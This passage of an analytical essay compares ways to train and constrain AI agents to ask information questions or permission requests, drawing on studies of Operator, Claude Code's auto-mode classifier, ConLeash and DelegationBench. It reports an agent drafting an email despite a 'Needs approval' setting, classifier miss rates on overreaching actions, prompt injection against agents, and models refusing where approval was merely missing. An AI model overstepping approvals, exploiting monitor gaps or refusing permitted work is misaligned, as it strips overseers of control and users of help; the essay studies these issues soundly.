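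Wang and colleagues also built 936 artificial cases from recorded actions, most of which changed a fact or a permission before the action ran. Software that kept using old approvals allowed an unsafe action in 702 of them. Software that started the final check with no earlier approvals allowed none, but it reached the right outcome in only 25% of cases when the user could answer four requests. With the graph, the figure was 91.7%. The researchers chose how often facts and permissions changed, so these rates don't predict results in ordinary use, but they do show that software can follow a strict rule about approvals without asking for everything again.

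Wang and colleagues used the graph to control actions as they happened, not to train an agent. But the graph determines whether an action may run, lacks something it requires, or breaks a rule, and a training program needs much the same classifications to calculate P and X.

### Early questions and late requests

Timing is a second reason to use separate rewards. If information is most useful at the start of a task and agents should ask permission just before they act, a bonus for asking early would improve information questions but lead agents to ask permission too soon.

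Gulati and colleagues tested the claim about information. They reasoned that an answer loses value as more of the agent's work depends on the missing fact. If C is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the fact, the answer can be worth at most 1 − C times its initial value. A missing goal affects almost everything the agent does, so its answer should lose value fast. A missing input, such as which data file to use, affects fewer steps.

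The table gives the chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, depending on when the experimenters supplied the missing information.

| Missing information | Never supplied | 10% of the way through | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool use | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Input, tool use | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Goal, code repair | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Input, code repair | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
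| Constraint, code repair | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

The earliest answer was best in every row, and results fell most steeply with delay when the goal was missing on the tool-use benchmark. The abstract also claims that answers after the midpoint leave agents worse off than never asking. This holds for some of the tool-use results but not for code repair, where even an answer at 90% was better than none. Timing made little difference on a third benchmark, which simulates office work. Each row covers only 18 to 31 model-task pairs, so the direction is more reliable than the exact numbers.

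When agents decided for themselves when to ask, they asked rather late. Each model was tested in 100 office-work sessions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of them, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

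The study did not include permission requests, so no comparable experiment supports the other half of the argument. That half relies on the fact that a request has to name a definite action, which an agent often can't do in its first turns. The artificial cases in which approvals went out of date offer some support, but they show only that old approvals are unsafe when circumstances change. An agent should sometimes ask early, such as when the deletion is its first step. A bonus for permission requests should therefore depend on whether the action is ready to run, not on how many turns have passed.

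### Where mistakes cost most

Permission requests would deserve their own reward if mistakes in consequential actions did far more harm than other mistakes. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon tested this in *SABER* (2025). They divided agents' steps into those that change the environment, such as cancelling a booking, and those that only gather information. For each attempt at a τ-bench task, they counted how far the number of steps of each type differed from that in a successful reference solution, then used logistic regression to estimate how each extra difference affected the odds of success.

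Each difference in the number of steps that change the environment cut the odds of success by 55% to 92% on airline tasks and by 87% to 96% on retail tasks, depending on the model. Each difference in the number of information-gathering steps cut the odds by less than 10%. For an agent with a 70% chance of success, a 92% cut in the odds lowers that chance to about 16%, while a 10% cut lowers it to about 68%. Steps that change the environment made up only 14% to 18% of the total.

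The exact sizes are uncertain because the paper gives different ranges in different places. A later passage puts the reduction at 57% to 82% for steps that change the environment and 7% to 15% for the others. The direction is the same throughout, but it is less informative than it seems because τ-bench scores an attempt largely by the final state of its database. An extra refund would almost certainly make an attempt fail, while an extra lookup, which leaves the database unchanged, hardly could. The regression is a good reason to focus on consequential actions, but it doesn't separate authorized steps from unauthorized ones, so it is no evidence that missing permission is a different problem from a mistaken belief.

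Cuadron and colleagues also built a safeguard. Before each step that changes the environment, a second model describes the step in plain language and asks the user to confirm it. The same model reminds the agent of the relevant rules and removes old material from its context. On a corrected version of τ-bench, the full safeguard raised a Qwen3 model's success rate from 58.5% to 78.2% on airline tasks and from 66.9% to 77.7% on retail tasks. Confirmation alone and reminders alone each added about 10 points on the airline tasks. The user had to confirm roughly one turn in six.

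This result complicates both sides' arguments. It shows that confirmations are useful even when task success is the only measure. But the benefit presumably came from simulated users who spotted wrong actions, and a single reward for the outcome already encourages that. Cuadron and colleagues suggest that developers could train such habits into the agent, for example with a loss function that focuses on the steps that turn success into failure, but they did not try it.

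### BlueLM-GUI: two actions and a shared reward

At least one developer uses separate actions for the two kinds of asking. vivo AI Lab's *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes BlueLM-GUI, an agent from the phone maker vivo that operates apps by tapping and swiping. Two of its 14 actions involve the user. It uses `clarify` when the instruction has several readings, and `call_user` when the next step has a consequence that only the user should accept, such as a payment or a deletion. After choosing `call_user`, the agent stops at the critical screen, explains the situation and gives control of the phone back to the user.

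The separation is not complete. The list of actions describes clarify as a way to "ask a question or confirmation", so the agent could also use it to get approval. And call_user goes further than a permission request, since the user can finish the critical step themselves. If the user presses "Pay", for example, the agent does not need authority to pay.

Training has three stages. In the first, the agent learns to produce all 14 actions in the right format. In the second, it learns from examples that experts have verified when to ask the user and when to go ahead. The third is reinforcement learning on real phones, where a language model judges each attempt. The reward for a whole attempt is

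R = 0.5 × (sub-goals reached / sub-goals needed) + 0.5 × (sub-goals needed / steps taken)

The judge also rates every step +1 if it was necessary, 0 if it was harmless but useless, and −1 if it took the task off course. Neither part of the reward has a term for clarify or call_user, so the reward for asking depends on whether the judge rates it as necessary.

Suppose the agent has to delete an old playlist, which takes four sub-goals and nine steps, or ten steps if it also hands over to the user with call_user. If the judge doesn't count the handover as a sub-goal, the agent earns 0.70 with it and 0.72 without it. If the judge counts it as a fifth sub-goal, the agent earns 0.75 with it and 0.68 without it. The reward therefore slightly discourages or clearly encourages the handover, depending on whether the judge counts it as a sub-goal, which the formula doesn't specify.

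During this stage, a safety audit blocks any action that involves money, private data or prohibited content. It protects the accounts on the training phones, and vivo uses the same audit in its product. But blocking a payment doesn't by itself teach the agent to ask first. Neither formula includes a penalty specifically for the attempt, so the agent won't learn to hand over control unless the judge marks the attempt down or gives credit for the handover. vivo also adds a term that keeps the policy close to its state after the second stage, partly to preserve the safety boundaries it learned in that stage.

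vivo AI Lab wrote a benchmark of 150 requests, nearly 40% of which require the agent to consult the user. An agent fails if it goes past a decision about money or private data without using call_user, even if it appears to complete the task. BlueLM-GUI succeeded on 87.4% of requests, ahead of the best competitor, ByteDance's Seed2.1-Pro, with 82.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56.9%. Qwen3.8-Max scored 64.2%, although it beat BlueLM-GUI by 85.3% to 84.9% on AndroidWorld, which tests whether agents can carry out phone tasks.

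vivo reads such gaps as evidence that skill at carrying out tasks does not extend to consulting the user and refusing. The benchmark also has many requests in which one task depends on the result of another, however, so asking may explain only part of the difference. The headline score does not separate the requests that call for consultation, but it does set a limit. About 19 of the 150 requests failed. Even if all 19 were among the roughly 60 that require consultation, BlueLM-GUI still handled about two thirds of those correctly. That is respectable, although vivo wrote the benchmark, drew on its own models' failures to do so and trained the judges.

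None of this evidence compares two actions with one, or separate rewards with a shared reward. BlueLM-GUI shows that a developer can teach an agent by example to distinguish information questions from permission requests, and that the agent can still be capable. It is unknown whether reinforcement learning made the agent better or worse at telling them apart.

### Confirmations in OpenAI's agents

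OpenAI has also trained its agents to ask permission, beginning with Operator, a browser agent released in January 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, the agent asks the user to take over to enter a password or payment details, and asks for approval before submitting an order or sending an email. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* lists these confirmations as a safety measure, along with monitoring and the refusal of high-risk tasks.

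Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, reports the card's figures. Without confirmations, Operator made errors on 13% of standard tasks, and serious ones, such as emailing the wrong person, on 5%. Confirmations reduced both rates by 90%, which would leave about 1.3% and 0.5%. These figures come from a model based on GPT-4o that OpenAI has since replaced, so they are a poor guide to current agents. Like those in SABER, they measure mistakes, which a person can correct only by noticing them on the confirmation screen.

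OpenAI based the next version of Operator on its o3 model. Its addendum on o3 Operator describes extra training data meant to teach "our decision boundaries on confirmations and refusals". Grouping confirmations with refusals suggests that OpenAI treats confirmation more as a question of what the agent may do than of what it needs to know. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explains that the company expanded on the earlier controls in July 2025, when it combined Operator's browser with a research agent and a terminal.

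The system card for o3 Operator lists confirmations as a defense against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page. The value of information doesn't account for this reason to ask, because an agent that has fallen for such instructions may be quite sure that it is doing what the user wants, and so expect to learn nothing by asking. If the agent always asks before the final step, the user can still stop it, unless the attack has also removed that habit.

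That habit also came from written instructions, which the researcher Johann Rehberger extracted from Operator and Willison quotes in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*. They tell the agent to ask for confirmation before the last step of any task with external side effects, including purchases, deletions and messages, but not before intermediate steps such as adding items to a cart. The agent is thus meant to ask permission just before the act, in line with the argument about timing. But because Operator had both the training and the instructions, we can't tell from its behavior how much the training achieved alone.

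### Labels that people disagree on

The most practical objection is that separate rewards need labels that people may not agree on. Somebody must decide whether a question sought a fact or approval, whether the agent was already authorized, and whether the request described the consequence well enough. Even the annotators of DelegationBench, who had the cases laid out for them, disagreed on some answers. A reward based on such labels would teach the agent one group's opinion about what "clear out" permits, along with random errors.

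Defenders can answer that only some of the conditions require judgment. The log of tool calls shows whether the request came before the act and whether the agent then ran the call it had described. People or models have to judge only the remaining conditions, and can do so one at a time. vivo offers some support for this approach. It replaced a single verdict on each attempt with a list of specific conditions that all had to hold, and had the judge score each attempt five times. The agent's success rate was 77.4% after training with the new scores, compared with 72.5% before. Since vivo made both changes together, the list may account for only part of the gain.

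A single reward does not avoid disputed labels either, because somebody has to specify the correct result. Cuadron and colleagues found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions in τ-bench and 53 of the 115 retail ones lacked necessary detail. One user asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the benchmark accepts only one. Some reference solutions cancelled a reservation without confirming with the user. An agent trained to match those solutions could lose reward for asking properly.

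People still disagree about what instructions like "clear out" permit, and a trainer can either leave such cases out or give partial credit. Leaving them out removes the cases in which an agent most needs guidance, and partial credit brings back the probability q that an instruction covers the action. Cases are easy to label when a written rule settles the matter, but a program that can tell afterwards that approval was missing could also have held the deletion until the developer approved it.

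## The case for checking permission outside the model

If the harness can hold a deletion until the developer approves it, the model may not have to learn when to ask permission. It could learn to ask only information questions and leave the harness to decide which actions need approval. The harness can tell whether a permanent deletion needs approval by looking up the company's written rules and what the developer has already approved. The model is better placed to decide whether to ask what "old" means, because that depends on the conversation, the logs and the agent's next steps.

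A check in the harness also works however confident the model is. An agent that is 99.5% sure the user would say yes may skip the request, but the harness still holds the deletion for approval. A reward can only approach an infinite penalty for unauthorized action, but the harness in effect applies one by blocking the action, much as vivo's safety audit blocks payments on its training phones. The company can also change the rules without retraining the model. If it decides that archiving needs approval too, an administrator adds a line to a settings file, whereas a model trained on the old rule would still archive without asking.

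Permission requests can also become more exact, because the harness builds them from the pending tool call instead of relying on the model to describe it. Trainers then don't need to label whether a permission request was complete or well timed. They can score the remaining information questions by their value of information, which measures how much the answers help.

### Two requests through one callback

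Anthropic's developer kit for Claude agents comes close to this division of work. When Claude lacks a fact, it calls a tool named AskUserQuestion. According to Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, each call contains one to four questions with two to four options each, and the application can also let the user type an answer. For the staging task, Claude might offer "unused for 30 days" and "unused for 90 days". The application shows the options and returns the developer's choice to Claude.

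For a permission request, the model doesn't have to decide to ask. It calls the tool that would do the work, such as a shell command that drops staging-2, and the harness checks the call before running it. Anthropic lists six steps:

1. Hooks, which are programs the developer supplies, can deny the call or let it continue.
2. Deny rules block any call that matches them.
3. Ask rules send matching calls to the user.
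4. The permission mode, a setting for the whole session, may approve the call. One mode approves edits to files in the project, for example.
5. Allow rules approve matching calls. Harmless calls, such as reading a file in the project, also pass here.
6. Anything still undecided goes to a callback named canUseTool, where the application usually asks the user.

Suppose the company has an ask rule for commands that drop a database, and the developer has an allow rule for every database command. The ask rule comes first, so the developer still has to approve the deletion. Telling Claude in a prompt that it may delete databases doesn't remove the need for approval. Anthropic explains that instructions affect what Claude tries to do, while the rules determine what the harness allows.

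AskUserQuestion leaves the sequence at the third step and goes to the same callback, even if an allow rule matches it. A stored rule can approve a deletion in advance, but it can't supply the cut-off the developer has in mind.

| | Information question | Permission request |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | The model calls AskUserQuestion | The model calls another tool, and the rules don't settle the call |
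| What the application receives | Questions with options | The tool's name and arguments |
| What it returns | The chosen options or typed text | Allow, with the original or changed arguments, or deny, with a message |
| Can a stored rule replace the user? | No | Usually |

In code, an answer to a question looks like an approved permission request because the application returns "allow" for both. For a question, "allow" only lets the question tool finish, with the user's answers in its arguments. When the model later tries to drop staging-2, the harness checks that call like any other.

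The developer can also approve a changed action, for instance by removing staging-3 from the command. This protects staging-3, but Claude receives only the result of the altered command, with no notice from the kit that it was altered, so the model can't learn from the correction. A refusal can be more informative, because the developer can use its message to explain that they want an archive instead of a deletion, which answers an information question the model didn't ask.

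### How auto mode decides

The harness can settle some undecided calls without asking a person. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has permission modes that range from manual, which lets only reads run without asking, to one for isolated machines that approves almost everything. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists AskUserQuestion among the few calls that no mode approves automatically.

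Auto mode lies between these extremes. A second model, the classifier, reviews actions and allows or blocks them. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and newer versions start in it on every plan when used in a terminal or in the VS Code editor.

The user's rules still apply first. Reads and most edits inside the project then pass without review, and nearly everything else goes to the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't argue for its own actions. When the classifier received the tool calls without the user's messages, it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

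These inputs are better for checking authorization than for checking facts. The classifier receives the developer's instruction to "clear out the old staging databases" and the agent's pending command to drop staging-2, but not the logs that show when somebody last used staging-2.

By default, the classifier blocks the deletion of a lasting resource that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name, so "clear out" would probably not be enough. The developer could clear the block by writing "permanently delete staging-2 and staging-3". Anthropic tells users to expect such an approval to cover only the named action, unless they say it is a standing approval. However, a limit such as "wait until I review before deploying" holds until the developer lifts it, even if the agent judges that the review has happened.

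The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons about whatever the first has flagged. Anthropic tested the stages on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees and on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions. With the second stage added, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the ordinary calls but missed 17% of the overreaching actions. Because that 17% comes from only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

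In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized that an action was dangerous but mistook something the user had said for consent. One user wrote "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as approval for overwriting the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried to fix such errors by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

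When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer way or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the harness goes back to prompting the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. If nobody is there to prompt, the action doesn't run. The harness also denies an action when the classifier returns no verdict.

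Auto mode also departs from the proposed division by encouraging Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, although Claude still asks when the prompt explicitly relies on it. The mode therefore discourages information questions, which the division leaves to the model, as well as removing most permission requests. Using a classifier to review deletions doesn't require discouraging those questions, since the classifier can't supply what the developer means by "old".

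### Where these designs fit

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) survey 21 proposed systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions, and try out five commercial agents. They compare how users state their rules, how a system turns those statements into rules it can apply, and how it enforces them.

Checking permission "outside the model" can mean very different designs. In Claude Code, ordinary software enforces structured, stored rules, manual prompts leave enforcement to the user, and auto mode is what the survey calls an AI guardrail, in which one model checks another. Stored rules hold no matter how confident the model is. Auto mode offers only part of that protection, because its classifier can also be confident and wrong.

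Of the 21 proposals Michael and Roesner examined, 12 keep the user's effort low, 11 have rules with a formal basis, and 12 have enforcement that gives the same result every time, but none fully achieves all three goals. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Commercial agents do better on that point, but tend to offer a choice between frequent prompts and an AI reviewer that users can barely inspect or control.

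Some of that choice is hidden. In the Claude chatbot, the researchers set a tool to "Needs approval", but Claude created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their request. OpenAI's Codex, by contrast, had a visible setting for automatic review, off by default. The survey tested five products in May and June 2026, so some details have probably changed. It did not include Claude Code's auto mode.

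### How people answer permission prompts

Anthropic's case for the classifier depends on evidence that people review permission requests poorly. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. Anthropic interprets the difference as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they are asked to approve more actions. Users' settings also suggest fatigue. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off.

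The 97% approval rate alone doesn't show whether users read the prompts. If 3% of Claude's proposed actions were wrong and users caught every one, they would also approve 97%. The approval rate for plans is a poor comparison, because people may reject a plan to improve it, while most commands are routine. To learn whether people read the prompts, an experimenter has to know which actions they should have refused.

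Anthropic therefore ran a study with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier caught 800 that the testers approved, and the testers caught six that the classifier allowed. Adding these testers' review to the classifier would therefore have raised the number of commands stopped only from 937 to 943.

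The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Some of the decline may be because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

Anthropic was testing its own product and had an interest in removing prompts that annoy its customers. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a bad approval could not destroy anything they cared about. A developer deciding whether to drop their own company's database might well do better than 13.6%. But real users could be several times as careful as the testers and still catch fewer dangerous commands than the classifier.

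The planted commands were also obviously dangerous, so they test the ability to spot harm more than the ability to judge permission. Deleting staging-2 looks routine and is a problem only if a company rule or the developer's wishes forbid it. The 52 real cases of overreach are closer to that situation, and the classifier caught about 83% of them.

Anthropic also compared sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the tester study because users choose their own modes, a model graded the harm, and flagged sessions aren't typical. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

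### What careless approvals teach an agent

The threshold for asking assumed that the user always answers correctly. Now let q be the probability that the user catches a wrong action. (This is a different quantity from the earlier q, the chance that an instruction covers an action.) If the user still approves every right action, asking is worth

p − (1 − p)(1 − q)L − c

because the loss L still occurs whenever the action is wrong and the user misses it. Acting at once is worth p − (1 − p)L, as before. Asking is therefore better than acting when

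q(1 − p)L > c

In the example without a backup, p was 0.97, L was 10 and c was 0.1. With a perfect user, the left side is 0.3, and the agent asks. With q = 0.136, the left side is about 0.04, and the agent deletes the databases without asking. Asking is worthwhile only if the user catches at least a third of wrong actions.

The table gives the range of confidence in which asking is better than both acting and doing nothing, with L = 10 and c = 0.1 throughout.

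| Who answers | q | q(1 − p)L at p = 0.97 | The agent asks when p is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect user | 1 | 0.30 | 10% and 99% |
| The classifier | 0.89 | 0.27 | 57% and 98.9% |
| Testers early in a session | 0.17 | 0.05 | 90.3% and 94.1% |
| Testers overall | 0.136 | 0.04 | 90.7% and 92.6% |
| Testers after 50 prompts | 0.05 | 0.015 | never |

An agent trained on users like these testers would hardly ever ask. Late in a session, it would either act or give up. That would be the correct response to its reward, because a permission request that nobody reads takes time and prevents little. The tester study provides little evidence about the value of information questions, because a person can't answer "30 days or 90?" by clicking "yes" without reading.

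Approvals are also poor labels for whether a request was needed. Suppose a trainer collects 1,000 requests, 30 of them for wrong actions, and marks each request as needed if the user refused and unnecessary if the user approved. With q = 0.136, users refuse about four of the 30 wrong actions, and the other 26 enter the training data as unnecessary requests. An approval can be a misleading label even when the user reviews the request carefully. If a company rule requires approval for permanent deletions, the agent needs to ask even when the developer is always going to agree.

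Adding the penalty u for unauthorized action would keep the agent asking, because a yes authorizes the deletion even if the developer didn't read the prompt. But such a request would do more to protect the agent's score than the databases.

User simulators cause the opposite error. A simulator that compares each action with the correct answer has a q close to 1, so the agent learns that confirmations are very useful. Cuadron and colleagues sent their confirmations to simulated users, and tired people would probably have helped much less. A trainer could set q to match real users, but the agent would then learn to stop asking them. Checking permission in the harness avoids both problems, because what the agent learned from its users' replies no longer affects whether it has to wait.

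### Fewer prompts with clearer choices

A harness that still relies on people might raise q by asking less often and offering better options. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) targets the usual choice between "Allow Once" and "Always Allow" for tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. "Always Allow" typically covers a whole tool, so a user who chooses it to let an agent search one project folder may also let it search the entire home directory.

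The ConLeash software describes each tool call by what it reads, where its output goes, how sensitive the data is and what effects it has. It then offers the user broader or narrower approvals. For a file search, the user might allow access to a single file, its folder or the whole project. ConLeash asks again only when a later call goes beyond that approval. Users can also state limits in ordinary language, and ConLeash turns these into rules that no later approval overrides.

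In a study with 16 people, 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. With ConLeash, 46.3% of their decisions were lasting approvals within a boundary, while with ordinary prompts, 13.3% were lasting approvals for a whole tool. Earlier approvals let 41.9% of calls run without a new prompt, and 15 of the 16 people preferred ConLeash. These results show that people will use narrower options, but they don't show how many wrong actions people would catch.

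Li and colleagues also replayed 50 work sessions from six developers, containing 1,435 tool calls. By their definition, 291 calls went beyond what the developer had approved. ConLeash detected 278 of them, while Claude Code's auto mode blocked six. In one case, an agent working in a folder called projectA deleted a folder in projectB, and auto mode allowed the deletion as an ordinary file operation.

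This doesn't contradict the 89% in Anthropic's study, because the classifier there checked for dangerous commands, while ConLeash checked for calls outside an earlier approval, many of which may have been harmless. Li and colleagues accept that auto mode was never designed to track such boundaries. The correct answers were based on their own definition, which favors ConLeash. Flagging 278 calls would also mean five or six new prompts per session. ConLeash needs a language model to describe each call, which takes 4.69 seconds unless the work is done in advance. Only the comparison with the stored rules is fully predictable, and it takes about 0.008 seconds.

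### Wishes the harness cannot see

A classifier can't account for facts missing from its input. Suppose a developer has given standing approval to delete any staging database unused for 30 days, but needs staging-3 for a demonstration on Friday and has forgotten to mention it. The approval covers the deletion, so both a stored rule and a classifier may allow it. A permission prompt that names staging-3 might remind the developer of the demonstration.

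A permission prompt might bring out the developer's wish, if the developer reads it, but the wish should come out earlier, through an information question or a plan. Users reject 39% of plans, so they evidently engage with plans more than with single commands. If Claude lists staging-2 and staging-3 in a plan, the developer can object before any deletion is pending. The harness can also treat silence as a lack of permission, as auto mode does when the user hasn't named the resource. That stops some unwanted actions but also leads to more blocks.

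Michael and Roesner's main complaint is that people lose track of what a reviewer decided for them. A developer who answers every prompt may notice a pattern, such as an agent repeatedly trying to access the production server, but is less likely to notice it when a classifier answers instead. Auto mode does list the actions it recently blocked, and Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes commands for changing the classifier's rules and inspecting the ones in force. Users can also add an ask rule so that a person still decides whether to allow a particular command. These controls help people who already know what worries them. However, the list of blocked actions doesn't show which risky actions the classifier allowed, which developers would most want to review.

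The most serious limit is that the model still chooses what to attempt. The harness can hold a command to delete staging-2, but it can't make the agent archive the database instead or stop the agent from guessing that "old" means 30 days. If the guess is wrong, the developer sees a precise request for the wrong deletion and, if tired, will probably approve it. Claude may also still make some permission decisions itself. In *Proceed Without Asking*, the blogger elliotmilco reports finding instructions in Claude's software that tell it to proceed with reversible actions and stop for destructive ones, though this is a single user's account.

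Defenders of the harness can accept all this, because they also want the agent to use judgment. They want a separate check that can catch the model's mistakes even when the model is confident. When auto mode blocks an action, it also gives the agent a reason and a chance to find a safer method, and training could reward the agent for finding one. The trainer would have to penalize the blocked attempt, though. Otherwise, the agent has no reason to avoid unauthorized actions and may try whatever looks useful, relying on the harness to block what isn't allowed.

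Even so, the agent has to work out what it is missing when the classifier blocks an action. If the classifier stops it from deleting staging-2 because the developer never named that database, the agent may need only approval, or it may not know which databases count as old.

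## Whether agents tell the two kinds apart when tested

When the harness stops an agent from deleting staging-2, the agent needs to know whether it lacks a fact or the developer's approval. DelegationBench is the most direct test of this ability. Pochampally wrote its 156 short scenarios, each with a user's instruction, some context and one proposed action. Ten models from five families chose among four responses: take the action, make a permission request, ask an information question, or refuse. The benchmark labels permission requests ASK and information questions REQUEST. Every model judged every scenario five times, giving 7,800 answers, and three computer-science students labeled the same scenarios.

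DelegationBench is a single-author preprint. Its scenarios are synthetic, so they can't show how often such situations come up in real use. Its advantage over most tests of agents' caution is that it scores information questions and permission requests separately.

### Recognizing what is missing

Twelve of the scenarios leave out a fact that the agent needs. In one, the user wants to archive "the final report", but two files have that name. The ten models chose an information question in all 600 of their answers to these scenarios.

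The result is clear, but the test was easy because the instructions defined both kinds of asking and told the models not to request information just to get permission. In the example with the two reports, the proposed tool call also had an empty field where the file should be. The students found these cases less obvious. Most students chose an information question in eight of the twelve cases and preferred to act in three, and they split three ways on the last. Because only eight cases had a majority label for missing information, Pochampally did not rank the models on that category.

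Models were less reliable at recognizing missing permission. Three OpenAI models gave a one-sentence reason for each answer. Pochampally had two other models read the reasons without the answers and decide which response each reason supported. The reason matched the answer for 99.0% of the permission requests and 92.1% of the information questions, but only 56.2% of the refusals. In 41 of the 146 refusals, the reason described missing permission. These models therefore mistook missing permission for a prohibition more often than for a missing fact. This matters because a developer who gets a refusal has nothing to approve.

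Pochampally's smaller study varied permission and information separately in 20 cases. Under the more lenient scoring, accuracy was 90.4% when the agent had permission and 79.6% when it did not. It was 91.6% when the facts were complete and 78.4% when one was missing. Neither missing permission nor a missing fact was clearly harder for the models to handle, but these figures are uncertain because of the scoring problem with questions that mix the two.

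### What makes a model hold back

Most of DelegationBench consists of 48 matched pairs of scenarios, with 12 pairs for each of four features. The scenarios in a pair are meant to differ in only one feature. In one pair, the proposed action is to move a meeting to 3 PM. The user asked for that change in one version, but only asked the agent to check the calendar for conflicts in the other. The agent has the same facts in both versions, so missing information can't explain a difference in its responses.

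The table shows, in percentage points, how much less often each model chose to act when the feature changed in a way that called for more caution.

| Model | Action not requested | Higher stakes | Can't be undone | Others will see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −92 | −42 | −47 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | −100 | −60 | −45 | −10 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −88 | −40 | −63 | −13 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −88 | −60 | −17 | −7 |
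| GPT-OSS-20B | −90 | −53 | −17 | +2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −78 | −65 | −63 | −10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −85 | −47 | −60 | −8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | −87 | −15 | −37 | −17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −93 | 0 | −20 | −3 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | −88 | −42 | −27 | −10 |
| Students (majority label) | −8 | −10 | −10 | 0 |

The first column is good evidence that models don't treat asking only as a way to get facts. All ten usually stopped when nobody had requested the action, even though they had the information needed to carry it out. They were also much stricter than the students. In eight of the 12 unrequested cases, most students favored acting. A student might see moving the meeting as a helpful way to resolve the conflict, while the models treated it as an unrequested edit.

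The figures for stakes and reversibility are less reliable because in 13 of those 24 pairs something else changed too, such as whether the task could succeed. When Pochampally left those pairs out, the effect of higher stakes on GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 42 points to 12, while the effects on Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rose to 76 and 100.

Agreement with the students was a poor guide to whether a model responded to such changes. Pochampally showed this with a simple keyword rule written after seeing the benchmark. The rule asks for information if the text contains one of 15 phrases that suggest a missing fact. Otherwise it asks permission if one of 14 risk words appears outside the instruction, and acts if none does. It matched the students' majority label on 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models, but its decision changed in only nine of the 48 pairs. The models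 responded in the intended direction in 22 to 34 pairs.

Rewarding agreement with these labels would therefore score the keyword rule above most of the models. Matched pairs would expose the reliance on keywords, but rewarding every change in behavior would go too far, because the students' votes moved in the intended direction in only 20 pairs.

The students also disagreed on some of the labels. They agreed less on which of the four responses was right (0.437) than on whether the agent should act (0.543), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A reward that depends on the kind of question would therefore have noisier labels than one that depends only on whether the agent stopped.

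The models' answers also depended on the wording of the choice. Across five equivalent formats, how often a model chose to act varied by up to 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and up to 52.5 for GPT-OSS-20B.

### From judging to acting

Pochampally then turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks. Each model had 15 simulated tools and up to three turns, with no proposed action to judge, and could ask the user a question instead of calling a tool. The table compares how often each model requested permission when judging a proposed action and when doing the task itself.

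| Model | Asked when judging | Asked when acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.6% | 14.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.0% | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 23.4% | 5.7% |

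Every model asked less often when it acted than when it judged. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the students most often and asked most often when judging, but once it had tools, it asked less often than every other model except GPT-OSS-20B. A developer who chose it for its careful judgments would get an agent that rarely asks before acting.

A shift to safer actions seems to explain little of the drop in how often agents asked. Two reviewers from Pochampally's lab checked 200 calls to the proposed tool, including some that agents made after receiving approval. After weighting the sample to represent all such calls, they estimated that about 95% did what the original proposal described.

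The cause is unknown because the two tests differ in several ways. In the second, the model has to write its own tool call, it answers in a different format, and the instructions don't mention permission. The last difference may matter a good deal, because when judging, the model only has to recognize a permission request as the right option on a list, but when acting, it has to think of asking permission itself, as a deployed agent often must.

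### What agents do after a yes

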